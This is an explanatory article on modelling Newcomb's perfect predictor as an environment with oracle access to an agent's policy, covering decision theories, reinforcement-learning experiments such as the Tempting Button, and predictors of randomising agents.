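# Oracle access to an agent's policy as a model of the perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem

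## Newcomb's problem, policies, environments and oracles

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory in which a person must choose between two options after someone else has predicted the choice and set the payoffs according to that prediction. Most versions require only a very reliable predictor, but some require one that is never wrong, and defining such a predictor exactly takes some work. One proposal is to give the agent's environment *oracle access* to the agent's policy, so that what the agent receives can depend on what it would do in any situation as well as on what it does. The proposal combines the standard model of an agent acting in an environment with the notion of an oracle, which Alan Turing introduced in the 1930s.

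### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit with introducing the puzzle to philosophers. In 1974, Martin Gardner gave most of his Scientific American column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who restated the problem and discussed readers' letters about it.

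In that restatement, a Being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including yours, sets out two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000, and box 2 holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box 2. Before you choose, the Being predicts what you will do. It puts the million in box 2 if it predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves box 2 empty if it predicts that you will take both or let some random event decide. You know these rules, but you don't know the prediction when you choose. Philosophers call taking only box 2 one-boxing and taking both boxes two-boxing.

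| | The million is in box 2 | Box 2 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

One argument for one-boxing compares the options' expected utilities, the averages of their possible payoffs weighted by probability. Suppose the Being is right with probability p whichever option you take, and you value money in proportion to its amount. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. At p = 0.99, these are $990,000 and $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected utility for any p above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

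The other argument appeals to dominance. The Being has already made its prediction, and the million is either in the box or not. If it is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way you are $1,000 better off with both boxes, and you do not need to know which column of the table you are in.

Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, and five recommended cheating. Thirteen judged the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four maintained that the predictor cannot exist because assuming its existence leads to a contradiction. Those four were partly right, since a perfect predictor does lead to a contradiction for some agents and some arrangements. Much of the work on the oracle model is about identifying these cases.

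Many letter writers argued that the dominance argument applies only when the probabilities of the two columns don't depend on your choice, and that here they do. Nozick had considered and rejected this reply in his essay, and he gave Gardner's readers the case that had changed his mind. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and T did not carry the gene for it. The gene also makes people inclined toward scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer being an academic to being a baseball player, whether or not he has the gene, but he takes up baseball because he reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that S is his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career is evidence about who his father is but cannot change it. Nozick therefore thought the question was whether an action *influences*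 the state of the world. By that test, he held, the dominance argument still applies to the two boxes, though less clearly than it does to the man and his father.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers developed a general theory on each side of this disagreement. In causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it would cause. Anything the action cannot influence, such as a prediction made yesterday, has the same probability whichever action the agent considers. In evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by how well things are likely to turn out, given that the agent takes it. The action then counts as evidence about everything correlated with it, including things it cannot influence.

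Evidential and causal decision theory differ in one term of a formula. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write s for a hidden state of the world, here the contents of box 2, and a for the action. Both theories average the payoff over the possible values of s. Evidential decision theory weights them by P(s | a), the probability of the state given the action, which gives the calculation above and recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory weights them by P(s), the probability the agent gave the state beforehand. If the agent gave probability q to the million being in box 2, the expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing has the higher expected payoff for every q, so causal decision theory recommends it.

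Two-boxers know that they will probably leave with $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. The dispute over what rationality requires here is separate from the question of what a perfect predictor is, though each side's arguments depend on some answer to that question.

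### Histories, policies and environments

Philosophers usually treat Newcomb's problem as a single choice, but computer scientists who study agents work with a longer exchange in which the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. An *environment*, in the ordinary sense, is a rule that gives the next observation and reward from the history alone.

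*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the arrangement to a video game. The player sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and the game is a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. The pictures don't depend on what the player is thinking or would have pressed in another situation.

A smaller game shows who does what. Picture a console with two buttons, left and right, and a lamp that starts out green. Pressing left turns the lamp red and earns nothing. Pressing right leaves it green and earns 1 point. A second press ends the game: on a red lamp, left earns 5 points and right earns none, while on a green lamp either button earns 1. Now take the policy "press left first; if the lamp then turns red, press left again; after right and a green lamp, press right". Leaving the points out of the history, the game runs like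 this:

1. The lamp shows green, so the history is (green).
2. The policy gives "left" for that history, which becomes (green, left).
3. From (green, left) the environment gives a red lamp and 0 points. The history is now (green, left, red).
4. The policy gives "left" again. The environment pays 5 points and the game ends.

The last clause of the policy, about what to press after right and green, was not used, but it is still part of the policy. An agent that plans ahead does not yet know which observations it will get, so, as Everitt and colleagues put it, the plan has to cover however the history plays out. A complete policy even has entries for histories that this console never produces, such as one in which the lamp stays green after the agent presses left.

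The console can bring the agent to three points at which it must press something, so there are eight policies that never randomise, but a game can go only four ways. Each of the four results from two policies that differ only in what they would press at a point neither reaches. The console must give both policies the same payoff because it works from the history, and their histories are identical. In every ordinary environment, what a policy would do after histories that do not occur has no effect on what the agent gets.

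Everitt and colleagues call the model "dualistic", since the environment has no information about the agent except its actions, and they regard this as accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. The model fails for Newcomb's problem because the Being fills the box before you act, when the history contains no action of yours. A one-boxer and a two-boxer have the same history at that point, so an ordinary environment, which works from the history alone, must treat them alike. Even if it fills the box at random, it must use the same odds for both. Two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead for everyone.

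The environment could cheat by leaving box 2 undecided until you have chosen, then putting the million in if you left box 1 alone. This gives the right payoffs, and one of Gardner's correspondents, Robert Heppe, maintained that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a game in which the human moves first and openly. But the cheat works only if nobody sees inside box 2 before you choose. Answering a different letter, Nozick imagined a box 2 that is transparent on its far side, with an onlooker who has been staring into it for a week before you choose. The environment then has to settle the contents a week before you act, so it needs a fact about your policy.

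### What an oracle is

Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute, has a standard way of supplying a missing fact without explaining where it comes from. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) supposed that mathematicians had "some unspecified means" of solving a large class of problems about numbers, including Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. He called this means an oracle and declined to describe it further, except to say that "it cannot be a machine", since no machine can solve every problem in the class.

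A Turing machine follows a table that determines its next move from its internal state and the symbol it is reading. Turing added an oracle by giving the machine one special state that has no entry in the table. When the machine enters that state with a question written on its tape, it moves to one of two other states, depending on whether the true answer is yes or no, and then continues to follow the table. The oracle always answers correctly in a single step, and the definition does not specify how it finds the answer.

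The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* treats the oracle as a mathematical tool for studying what would be computable *relative* to a given source of answers. Nobody proposes to build one. Adding an oracle settles the old questions but creates new ones about the machines that use it. Turing proved that none of these machines can determine, for every machine of the same kind, whether it goes on printing digits for ever.

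The word "oracle" can mislead. Turing's oracle answers questions that already have definite mathematical answers, whereas a fortune-teller's oracle foresees events. Some writers on AI safety also use the word for an AI system that only answers questions, but such a system, unlike Turing's oracle, has a mechanism and can make mistakes.

Policies suit this treatment well because a policy is a function, with a definite output for each history, and one can posit an oracle that returns that output. The output may be trivial to work out. The console policy above, for example, fits on one line, and reading it requires no uncomputable powers. The oracle is useful here because it guarantees a correct answer, both for the history that occurs and for histories that never do.

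### From a track record to a predictor that cannot be wrong

Nozick's description contains no such guarantee. He specifies a run of correct predictions and your enormous confidence in the next one, and he says the Being could be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains, or God. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, point out that he required high accuracy but not certainty, which kept backward causation out of the problem.

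The obvious way to strengthen this is to make the next prediction certain to be right. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, defines an infallible predictor as one that is "certainly actually correct", according to its abstract on PhilPapers. A prediction can be certain to match what you actually do even if it would have been false had you done something else. Causal decision theorists rely on this possibility when they maintain, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, that someone who one-boxes before an infallible predictor would still have done better by taking both boxes. They are comparing a cell of the payoff table that occurs with one that never does. A predictor that *cannot* be wrong would have to match your choice whatever you chose, so the outcomes in the $1,001,000 and $0 cells would be impossible.

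This stronger condition is hard to express in probability theory. Wolpert and Benford write perfect accuracy as a conditional probability: given that you choose y, the prediction is y with probability 1. (They also argue that perfection is inessential, because the conflict they find in the problem arises at almost any level of accuracy.) Their condition covers only choices that have some probability of happening. If you are sure to one-box, it doesn't specify what the Being would have predicted had you been a two-boxer, which you would want to know when weighing the options. By contrast, the hidden-state model of Everitt and colleagues requires every action to have positive probability in every hidden state, because otherwise the agent could not reason about taking it. But if the hidden state contains the prediction, this requirement gives every prediction some chance of being false.

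A track record is too weak to define a perfect predictor, a conditional probability is undefined for choices the agent never makes, and a hidden state that leaves every action possible rules out perfect prediction. An ordinary environment also cannot fill the box in time. What kind of mathematical object is right about whatever the agent would do and has its answer ready before the agent acts?

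## An environment that can query the agent's policy

An agent's policy already has an entry for the history in which the agent stands in front of two boxes. A predictor that can look up that entry doesn't need a theory of the agent's brain or a record of past successes.

A *policy-dependent environment* is one whose outputs depend on the agent's policy as well as on the history. The most direct way to build one is to give the environment oracle access to the policy, so that it can query what the agent would do on any history and always receive the true answer. A *hypothetical query* is a query about a history that need not occur.

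An ordinary environment cannot get this information by testing the agent. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) describes an environment that sends the agent down one path, records what it does, then rewinds itself and sends the agent down another. The agent still remembers the first path, which may change how it acts on the second, whereas an oracle query adds nothing to its memory.

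### Three definitions

Alexander and colleagues work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. An ordinary environment μ takes a history h and returns the next *percept*, μ(h), which consists of an observation and a reward. Their *extended environment* also takes the agent's policy π as input and returns μ(π, h). Nothing changes for the agent, so a program designed for ordinary environments can run in an extended one.

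Newcomb's problem then goes as follows:

1. The environment shows the agent two closed boxes. Every policy gets this same observation, so the history is (boxes).
2. The environment queries the policy on the history (boxes). If the answer is "one-box", it puts $1,000,000 in box 2. Otherwise it leaves box 2 empty.
3. The agent acts, and its action is π(boxes).
4. The environment pays out what is in box 2, plus $1,000 if the agent took both boxes.

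Under the one-boxing policy, the query returns "one-box", the environment puts the million in the box, and the agent leaves with $1,000,000. Under the two-boxing policy, the query returns "two-box", and the agent leaves with $1,000. The query in step 2 does not take the agent's actual action as input, so the environment can make it a week before the agent chooses. Nozick's onlooker, who can see into the box through its transparent side, will then see nothing change when the agent chooses.

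The function μ also assigns a value to the one-boxing policy paired with the action "two-box". That value is $1,001,000, the payoff to which causal decision theorists appeal, but an agent with this kind of policy never receives it because the pair never occurs.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) starts from a more everyday case. Suppose a self-driving car tests a careful and an aggressive style by picking one at random each morning, and other drivers cannot tell which it picked. The test might well favour careful driving. But once a whole fleet drives carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers cut the cars off, and journeys take longer than the test suggested. These drivers have no oracle, but they know the car's reputation, so its journey times depend on its policy as well as on what it does that day.

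A *Newcomblike decision process* is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, modified so that the next state and the reward depend on the agent's policy as well as on the current state and action. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The transition rule is T(s, a, π) and the reward rule is R(s, a, s′, π), where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and π the policy. Both rules are defined even for actions that the policy never takes.

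Newcomb's problem needs only one state here. Bell and colleagues make the transparent box worth 5 and the full opaque box worth 10. A policy that always one-boxes earns 10, and one that always two-boxes earns 5. If you hold π fixed and vary the action, two-boxing is always better by 5, which is the dominance argument. If you vary π, the reward rises with the probability of one-boxing. Both sides of the philosophical dispute use the same formula, but they disagree about which input to R the agent should see itself as choosing, the action or π.

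A third definition comes from infra-Bayesianism, an approach to learning in which an agent works with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. A *Newcombian problem* is a map ν from a policy and the observations so far to a probability distribution over the next observation. Actions are not inputs, because policies never randomise, so the policy and the observations determine the actions. If the observation is the amount won, ν gives "$1,000,000" with certainty for the one-boxing policy and "$1,000" with certainty for the two-boxing policy. The definition cannot represent an agent that two-boxes after the environment has consulted a one-boxing policy.

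| | The environment's rule takes | and returns | Two-boxing with a full box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended environment | policy and full history | one percept | has a value, never occurs |
| Newcomblike decision process | policy, state and action | chances of each next state and reward | has a value, occurs only if the policy randomises |
| Newcombian problem | policy and past observations | chances of each next observation | has no value |

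The definitions also differ in which histories the environment can query. As Alexander and colleagues describe it, a Newcomblike decision process can query the policy only on histories that differ from the true one in the latest observation, while an extended environment can query it on any history. Their formal definition of extended environments leaves out chance to keep the mathematics simple, so it does not strictly contain the Newcomblike processes, though their software version does.

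The environment need not be a rational opponent. In a Stackelberg game, a similar arrangement from game theory, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower plays a best response to it. Bell and colleagues point out that their environments can instead respond to the policy in any way. The Being in Newcomb's problem has no payoffs of its own, so it fits their model better than it fits a game.

An environment that can query the agent's policy can also model an unreliable predictor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment with $1 in the transparent box, $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a predictor that reads the policy with an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, where 1 is perfect prediction. The agent expects 10α dollars if its policy always one-boxes and 1 + 10(1 − α) dollars if it always two-boxes. The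 two are equal at α = 0.55, and the learning agent, which knew the reward structure, consistently chose the better policy on either side of that point.

### How much of the policy the environment can see

An environment's access to the agent's policy can be stronger or weaker. The weakest form allows finitely many black-box queries, and Newcomb's problem needs only one. The environment works like a Turing oracle machine with the policy as its oracle, and it must produce a percept after finitely many queries.

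The software of Alexander and colleagues lets the environment query the agent's policy by giving it a recipe for making fresh, untrained copies of the agent. To query the policy on a history, the environment trains a copy on that history and observes its next action. Some queries require a lot of computation. For example, one environment rewards the agent for acting as it would if the history had happened in reverse order. Each new turn adds an event to the beginning of the reversed history, so the environment has to train a new copy from scratch every time. Alexander and colleagues judged this environment impractical to run.

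Other questions about a policy can't be settled by any finite number of queries. Suppose the environment offers you two boxes every day forever, and on the first morning it pays a bonus if your policy never one-boxes, whatever the history. There are infinitely many histories to check. If the environment queries a million of them, gets "two-box" each time, and pays, it will also wrongly pay a policy that two-boxes on those million histories but one-boxes on another, because both policies give the same answers. More queries don't solve this, since a policy could still one-box on a history that wasn't queried. A single answer of "one-box", however, is enough to show that the bonus isn't due. If the game has a last day and each observation comes from a finite list, the environment can check every history.

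The formal definitions allow functions that no such procedure can compute. In an extended environment, μ may be *any* function of the policy. For example, "Pay the bonus if π never one-boxes" has a definite value for every π, even though no finite series of questions is enough to compute it. Anyone who uses the full definition assumes a predictor that can take in infinitely many facts at once.

An environment that reads the agent's source code can distinguish programs that differ internally but give the same action on every history. Such programs have the same policy, so an environment that only queries the policy cannot distinguish them, and neither can one that depends on the whole policy in an arbitrary way.

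Alexander and colleagues give an example of an environment that uses this. It copies the agent's program and halves the copy's learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience changes its behaviour. The agent gets +1 whenever its action matches what the copy would have done and −1 whenever it does not. Two programs that behave identically can score differently in this environment. Suppose both have a learning-rate setting of 0.1, but the first uses that setting while the second ignores it and uses a 0.1 written elsewhere in its code. The first program's copy learns more slowly, so the program loses a point whenever a slower learner would have acted differently. The second program earns +1 on every turn because changing the unused setting does not affect its copy's behaviour.

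An environment that responds differently to two programs for the same agent is no longer responding to what the agent would do. The same paper's general definition of a computable extended environment excludes such environments. It allows the environment to receive a program, but requires it to respond alike to every program for the same agent. Source code is also less useful than it sounds for answering questions about behaviour. A reader who finds no instruction to one-box in a program can conclude that it never one-boxes, which no finite set of queries could establish. But no method settles this for every program, and Bell and colleagues note that even the exact probabilities with which a program acts may be infeasible to extract from its code.

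### Why one-way access cannot lead to a contradiction

Letting the environment depend on the agent while the agent depends on the environment looks circular. It is harmless under four conditions:

- **The policy is complete and fixed.** It gives exactly one action for every history, and it does not change during the game. A learning agent qualifies, because whatever it has learned by some point is a function of the history up to that point.
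- **The oracle is truthful.** Every query gets its answer from this same policy.
- **The environment always responds.** For every policy and history, its rule returns exactly one percept. This excludes, for example, a program that tries to settle its first percept by simulating the whole game, itself included, and so never finishes.
- **Access runs one way.** The policy works from the history alone and does not query the environment.

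The policy and the environment's rule together determine exactly one course of events. The proof is by induction on the number of turns and follows the recursion that Alexander and colleagues use to define the interaction. The history starts empty, so the environment's rule returns one first percept, x₁ = μ(π, ⟨⟩), and the policy gives one action for it, y₁ = π(x₁). Now suppose that only one history is possible after n turns. The environment returns one percept for that history, xₙ₊₁ = μ(π, x₁y₁…xₙyₙ), and the policy gives one action in reply, yₙ₊₁ = π(x₁y₁…xₙ₊₁). So only one history is possible after n + 1 turns, and the same holds for every later turn.

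The queries do not invalidate this argument. When the environment queries a history h′, it receives π(h′), which does not depend on anything the environment has yet to do. The policy is like a table filled in before the game starts. The environment can read any rows, in any order, without changing them.

The same reasoning shows why the predictor is never wrong. If the environment queries the policy on a history h and h then occurs, the prediction and the action are both π(h). If h does not occur, the answer still correctly describes what the agent would have done, but it is not a prediction of any actual action.

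Any argument that derives a contradiction from a perfect predictor must therefore violate one of the four conditions. For example, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin has no single action for the oracle to report, and an agent that can consult the predictor violates the condition that access is one-way.

Some environments seem paradoxical and still satisfy all four. One in Alexander and colleagues compares each action with the one the agent would have taken on the same history if every reward in it had been zero. It pays +1 if they match and −1 if they do not, so it rewards agents for ignoring rewards. If an agent notices this and complies because it is rewarded for doing so, it is hard to say whether it is ignoring rewards. The outcome is still always determined. Take the policy "press right if the latest reward was positive, otherwise press left". The first reward is 0, so the agent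 presses left, which matches, and it gets +1. It then presses right, but with the rewards set to zero it would have pressed left, so it gets −1 and goes back to pressing left. This cycle repeats forever, and the agent's average reward tends to 0.

### The same actions for different rewards

In a policy-dependent environment, unlike an ordinary one, the agent's reward can depend on what its policy would do after histories that do not occur, including histories that could not occur with this agent in any environment.

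Alexander and colleagues call a history possible for an agent if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point. If two policies agree on all possible histories, they act identically in every ordinary environment, by the same induction as above, but they may disagree on impossible histories. For example, on the console from the previous section, one policy might press left whatever happens, while another presses left unless it has ever pressed right, in which case it presses right from then on. The second policy starts by pressing left and so never presses right, which means no test in an ordinary environment can distinguish it from the first.

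In another environment, the lamp stays green, and on every turn the environment queries what the policy would do after the history (green, right, green). It gives 1 point if the answer is "right". Both agents always press left, but only the one with the exception in its rule receives points. Alexander and colleagues liken such a query to simulating what an agent would do just after jumping off a bridge, while doubting that it would ever jump.

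Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all ordinary environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Alexander and colleagues extend this average to policy-dependent environments to measure self-reflection. They argue that an agent would have to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well in many of these environments. Their Proposition 6 shows that the new measure can distinguish agents that act alike on every possible history, which Legg and Hutter's measure cannot do.

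### The Tempting Button

One environment from the same paper has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but it repeats, so a learning agent can practise. On each turn the agent is in a room that contains a button with probability 25%. If there is a button, pushing it gives a reward of +1 and not pushing it gives −1. If there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect the reward. Instead, the environment queries the agent's policy to determine what the agent would have done if the latest observation had been a button. The reward is −1 if the agent would have pushed it and +1 if not.

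Whenever there is a button, pushing it earns 2 points more than not pushing it and doesn't reduce later rewards. But an agent that always pushes averages 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5 points per turn. One that never pushes loses a point in a quarter of the rooms and gains one in the rest, so it averages +0.5.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning programs in this environment for 100,000 steps on each of five random seeds. Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action after each observation, averaged −0.449 per turn. DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, averaged −0.467. A2C and PPO, which train a network to adjust the probability of each action directly, averaged −0.498 and −0.242. Flipping a coin at every button would average 0, so all four did worse than chance. An agent that pushes the same fraction f of real and hypothetical buttons averages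 0.5 − f. By that formula, A2C pushed nearly all the buttons and PPO about three quarters.

The programs failed because they credit rewards to the actions that came just before. In a room with a button, they correctly learn that pushing it earns a reward. In a room without one, the losses come whatever the agent does and look like bad luck. Alexander and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover the connection between these losses and its policy only by asking itself what it would do if there were a button, which seems too strong. Without any introspection, an agent could leave every button alone for a thousand turns, push every button for the next thousand, and compare the totals, which would differ by one point per turn. But it would have to test policies rather than individual actions, and none of these four programs does that.

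### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also tried to improve such agents with a simple modification called the reality check. Before acting, the modified agent compares each action in its history with what it would itself have done at that point. If they all match, it acts as the original agent would. If any differs, it repeats its first action from then on. Alexander and colleagues liken the check to asking "How did I get here?" when you suspect you are dreaming.

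On a history that really happens, every action matches, so the modified agent never freezes, and in ordinary environments it is indistinguishable from the original. It behaves differently only on impossible histories, where it freezes and repeats its first action. In the environment that rewards agents for ignoring rewards, the history with its rewards set to zero will sooner or later contain an action that the agent would not have taken without those rewards. From then on, the environment's simulated copy of the agent is frozen, and the agent earns rewards by repeating its first action, which an ordinary learner can pick up easily.

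To measure the effect, they ran each agent for 100,000 steps in each of 25 extended environments and in each one's opposite, which reverses the sign of every reward. An agent that ignores its surroundings scores 0 overall.

| | Original | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |
| "Simple" | 0.757 | 0.715 |

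All four learning programs improved, PPO by far the most. A later version of the paper combined two of the extended environments with CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent had to balance the pole and pass the environment's test of its hypothetical behaviour. Across 10,000 episodes, repeated with ten random seeds, the reality check significantly improved both DQN and PPO.

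The last row of the table suggests caution about what the battery measures. "Simple" picks the first action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation. It hardly learns and does not reflect, yet it outscored every learning program, with or without the reality check. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their environments, which they chose for theoretical interest. They also concede that one could build an environment that punishes agents for freezing, though they consider such an environment contrived.

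The reality check does not help with the Tempting Button. The environment there alters only the latest observation, so the agent really took every action in the altered history, in response to observations it really had. The altered history passes the check, and the copy pushes the button as before. The check does not help in Newcomb's problem either, because the query concerns a history with no actions to check. To do better in either problem, the agent has to change what it would do in a situation that can really arise.

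## Predicting an agent that randomises

The environment in the previous section could predict the agent perfectly because the policy gave one action for every history. Many policies give probabilities instead. Suppose your policy is to toss a fair coin in front of the boxes, then take only box 2 if it lands heads and both boxes if it lands tails. A week earlier, the Being queries your policy on the history (boxes). The oracle can report only a probability of one half for each action, because that is all the policy contains, and you haven't tossed the coin yet.

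The oracle could return the probability of each action. This is a *probability prediction*, and it is perfect if the agent acts with exactly those probabilities. Or the oracle could return the action that the coin will lead to, which is an *action prediction*. The two are equivalent only when the policy never randomises. When it does randomise, what a perfect predictor can do to the agent depends on which kind of prediction it makes.

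Game theorists draw the same distinction. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which Bob sends a robot to play for him and Alice can pay to simulate the robot first. In *mixed-strategy simulation* she learns the probability of each action the robot might take, and in *pure-strategy simulation* she learns the action it will take. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors, and the robot uses an internal random number generator to play each move a third of the time. Alice learns nothing useful from mixed-strategy simulation, but with pure-strategy simulation she can win every game.

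Bob could also randomise by picking one of three robots, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. Alice's odds are the same as before if she doesn't simulate, but either kind of simulation now reveals the move, because Bob made his random choice before she looked. Likewise, if you toss your coin at home and then adopt whichever policy it picks, the policy the Being reads is deterministic. Randomising hides your action from the Being only if what it reads doesn't include the result.

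### Who can see the random bits

An agent's *random bits* are the coin tosses or random numbers it uses. A predictor can predict actions perfectly only if the agent doesn't randomise or the predictor has access to these bits. If the agent's most likely action has probability m given everything the predictor can read, any prediction is right with probability at most m, so the predictor can be certain only if m = 1. If the agent decides by tossing a fair coin that the predictor can't read, the predictor is right half the time, however much computing power it has.

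If the predictor has the bits, the argument from the previous section still applies. The agent's action is π(h, b), where h is the history and b is the bits. Once b is fixed, the policy gives one action for each history, so only one course of events is possible, and an oracle that returns π(h, b) is never wrong.

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which computes a long sequence from a starting number called the seed. Someone who has both the program and the seed can compute the sequence and predict the action, but someone with only the program can at best work out the probabilities. A truly random physical source has no seed, so an agent that uses one can't be predicted this way.

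Programmers face the same condition when they build policy-dependent environments. Alexander and colleagues' software queries an agent's policy by running copies of the agent. This is informative only if the copies do what the agent would do. The researchers call a class of agents *semi-deterministic* if any two copies that a program creates and trains identically within one run also act identically within that run. These agents can still randomise, because the copies may behave differently in another run.

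One way to achieve this is to have every copy read from a fixed pool of random numbers that the program generates in advance. For example, an agent might one-box on turn 7 if the seventh number in the pool is below 0.5. Before the program fills the pool, the agent's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Afterwards, a copy on turn 7 looks up the same number as the agent and makes the same choice. If they called a live random number generator instead, the copy and the agent would draw separate numbers, and the environment would get only a sample from the agent's probabilities.

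Alexander and colleagues also describe agents that work by reading and writing a common file. A simulated copy might change the file and so change what the real agent does. This would break the earlier argument in a different way, because that argument depends on the environment being able to read the policy without altering it.

### Death in Damascus

Death in Damascus shows most clearly how much the kind of prediction matters. Bell and colleagues take the problem from a 1976 paper by the philosophers Gibbard and Harper. Death will come for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you die if you and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen a city based on a prediction about you. Bell and colleagues score survival as 10 and death as 0. Let d be the probability that your policy keeps you in Damascus.

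If Death makes perfect action predictions, it goes to Damascus exactly when you stay there. Tossing coins doesn't help, because Death knows how they will land, so every policy scores 0 whatever the value of d. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) sets the problem in a deterministic world and adds a small penalty for travelling to Aleppo. Since nobody can escape this Death, evidential decision theory recommends staying in Damascus to avoid the penalty.

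In the version that Bell and colleagues formalise, Death knows only the probabilities of your choices. If you are in Damascus with probability d, Death goes there with probability d and to Aleppo with probability 1 − d, independently of where you end up. You survive if you and Death are in different cities, which has probability 2d(1 − d). This is 0 if you are sure to stay or sure to flee, and it reaches its maximum of one half at d = 0.5. The even mixture scores 5 on average and is the only optimal policy, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

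The even mixture is still the best policy, and still lets you survive half the time, if Death goes to whichever city you are more likely to choose instead of copying your odds. Your chance of survival against this Death is the smaller of d and 1 − d. At d = 0.9 that is 10%, compared with 18% against the Death that copies your odds.

The kind of prediction can also change which policy is best. Bell and colleagues use a variant in which dying in Aleppo scores 5 instead of 0. Under action prediction, you will die wherever you go, so the best policy is always to go to Aleppo, which scores 5. Under probability prediction, a policy that goes to Aleppo with probability a scores 20a − 15a² on average, which peaks at about 6.7 when a = 2/3.

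*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses the difference between pseudorandom and truly random choices in an argument against causal decision theory. Death can predict which city Carl, a causal decision theorist, will choose, even if Carl relies on pseudorandom numbers. Someone offers Carl a truly random coin for $1. He has a 50% chance of surviving if he bases his choice on the coin and is certain to die if he doesn't, so it seems well worth the dollar. But Carl evaluates each city by holding Death's location fixed, and once his beliefs settle, he expects to do as well by choosing a city himself as by tossing the coin. He therefore turns it down, even though he knows that Death will be wherever he is.

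*Functional Decision Theory* treats this mismatch between what Carl believes and what he calculates as a reason to suspect that his theory is wrong. The argument works only if Death predicts Carl's actions. If Death knew only Carl's probabilities, Carl could use an ordinary pseudorandom generator to choose evenly between the cities and survive half the time, and he would be right not to pay for the coin.

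### Newcomb's problem with a coin toss

In Newcomb's problem, action prediction and probability prediction give the same average payoff, at least if a Being that predicts probabilities fills box 2 with the same probability p with which you one-box. Under action prediction, you get $1,000,000 with probability p and $1,000 with probability 1 − p. Under probability prediction, box 2 contains p × $1,000,000 on average, and you collect the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p. The average payoff in both cases is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

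The averages agree because the contents of the two boxes simply add up. It makes no difference to the total whether the million arrives on the same occasions as the extra $1,000. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, the whole payoff depends on whether the prediction and the action coincide. The individual outcomes in Newcomb's problem do differ, as the odds for someone who tosses a fair coin show:

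| You leave with | Action prediction | Probability prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | never | 1/4 |
| $1,000,000 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $1,000 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $0 | never | 1/4 |
| Average | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The infra-Bayesian experiment with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one used a probability predictor. The previous section compared only the policies that always one-box or always two-box, but the agent in the experiment could also randomise between the two actions. If it one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. Drawing one action from the policy and reporting it correctly with probability α gives the same result.

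The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing, plus $1 whenever it two-boxes. Its expected reward is therefore

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p,

which rearranges to 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11). For a given α, this is a straight line in p, so mixing never beats the better of the two pure policies. The slope changes sign at the same threshold as before, α = 0.55, where every policy earns $5.50.

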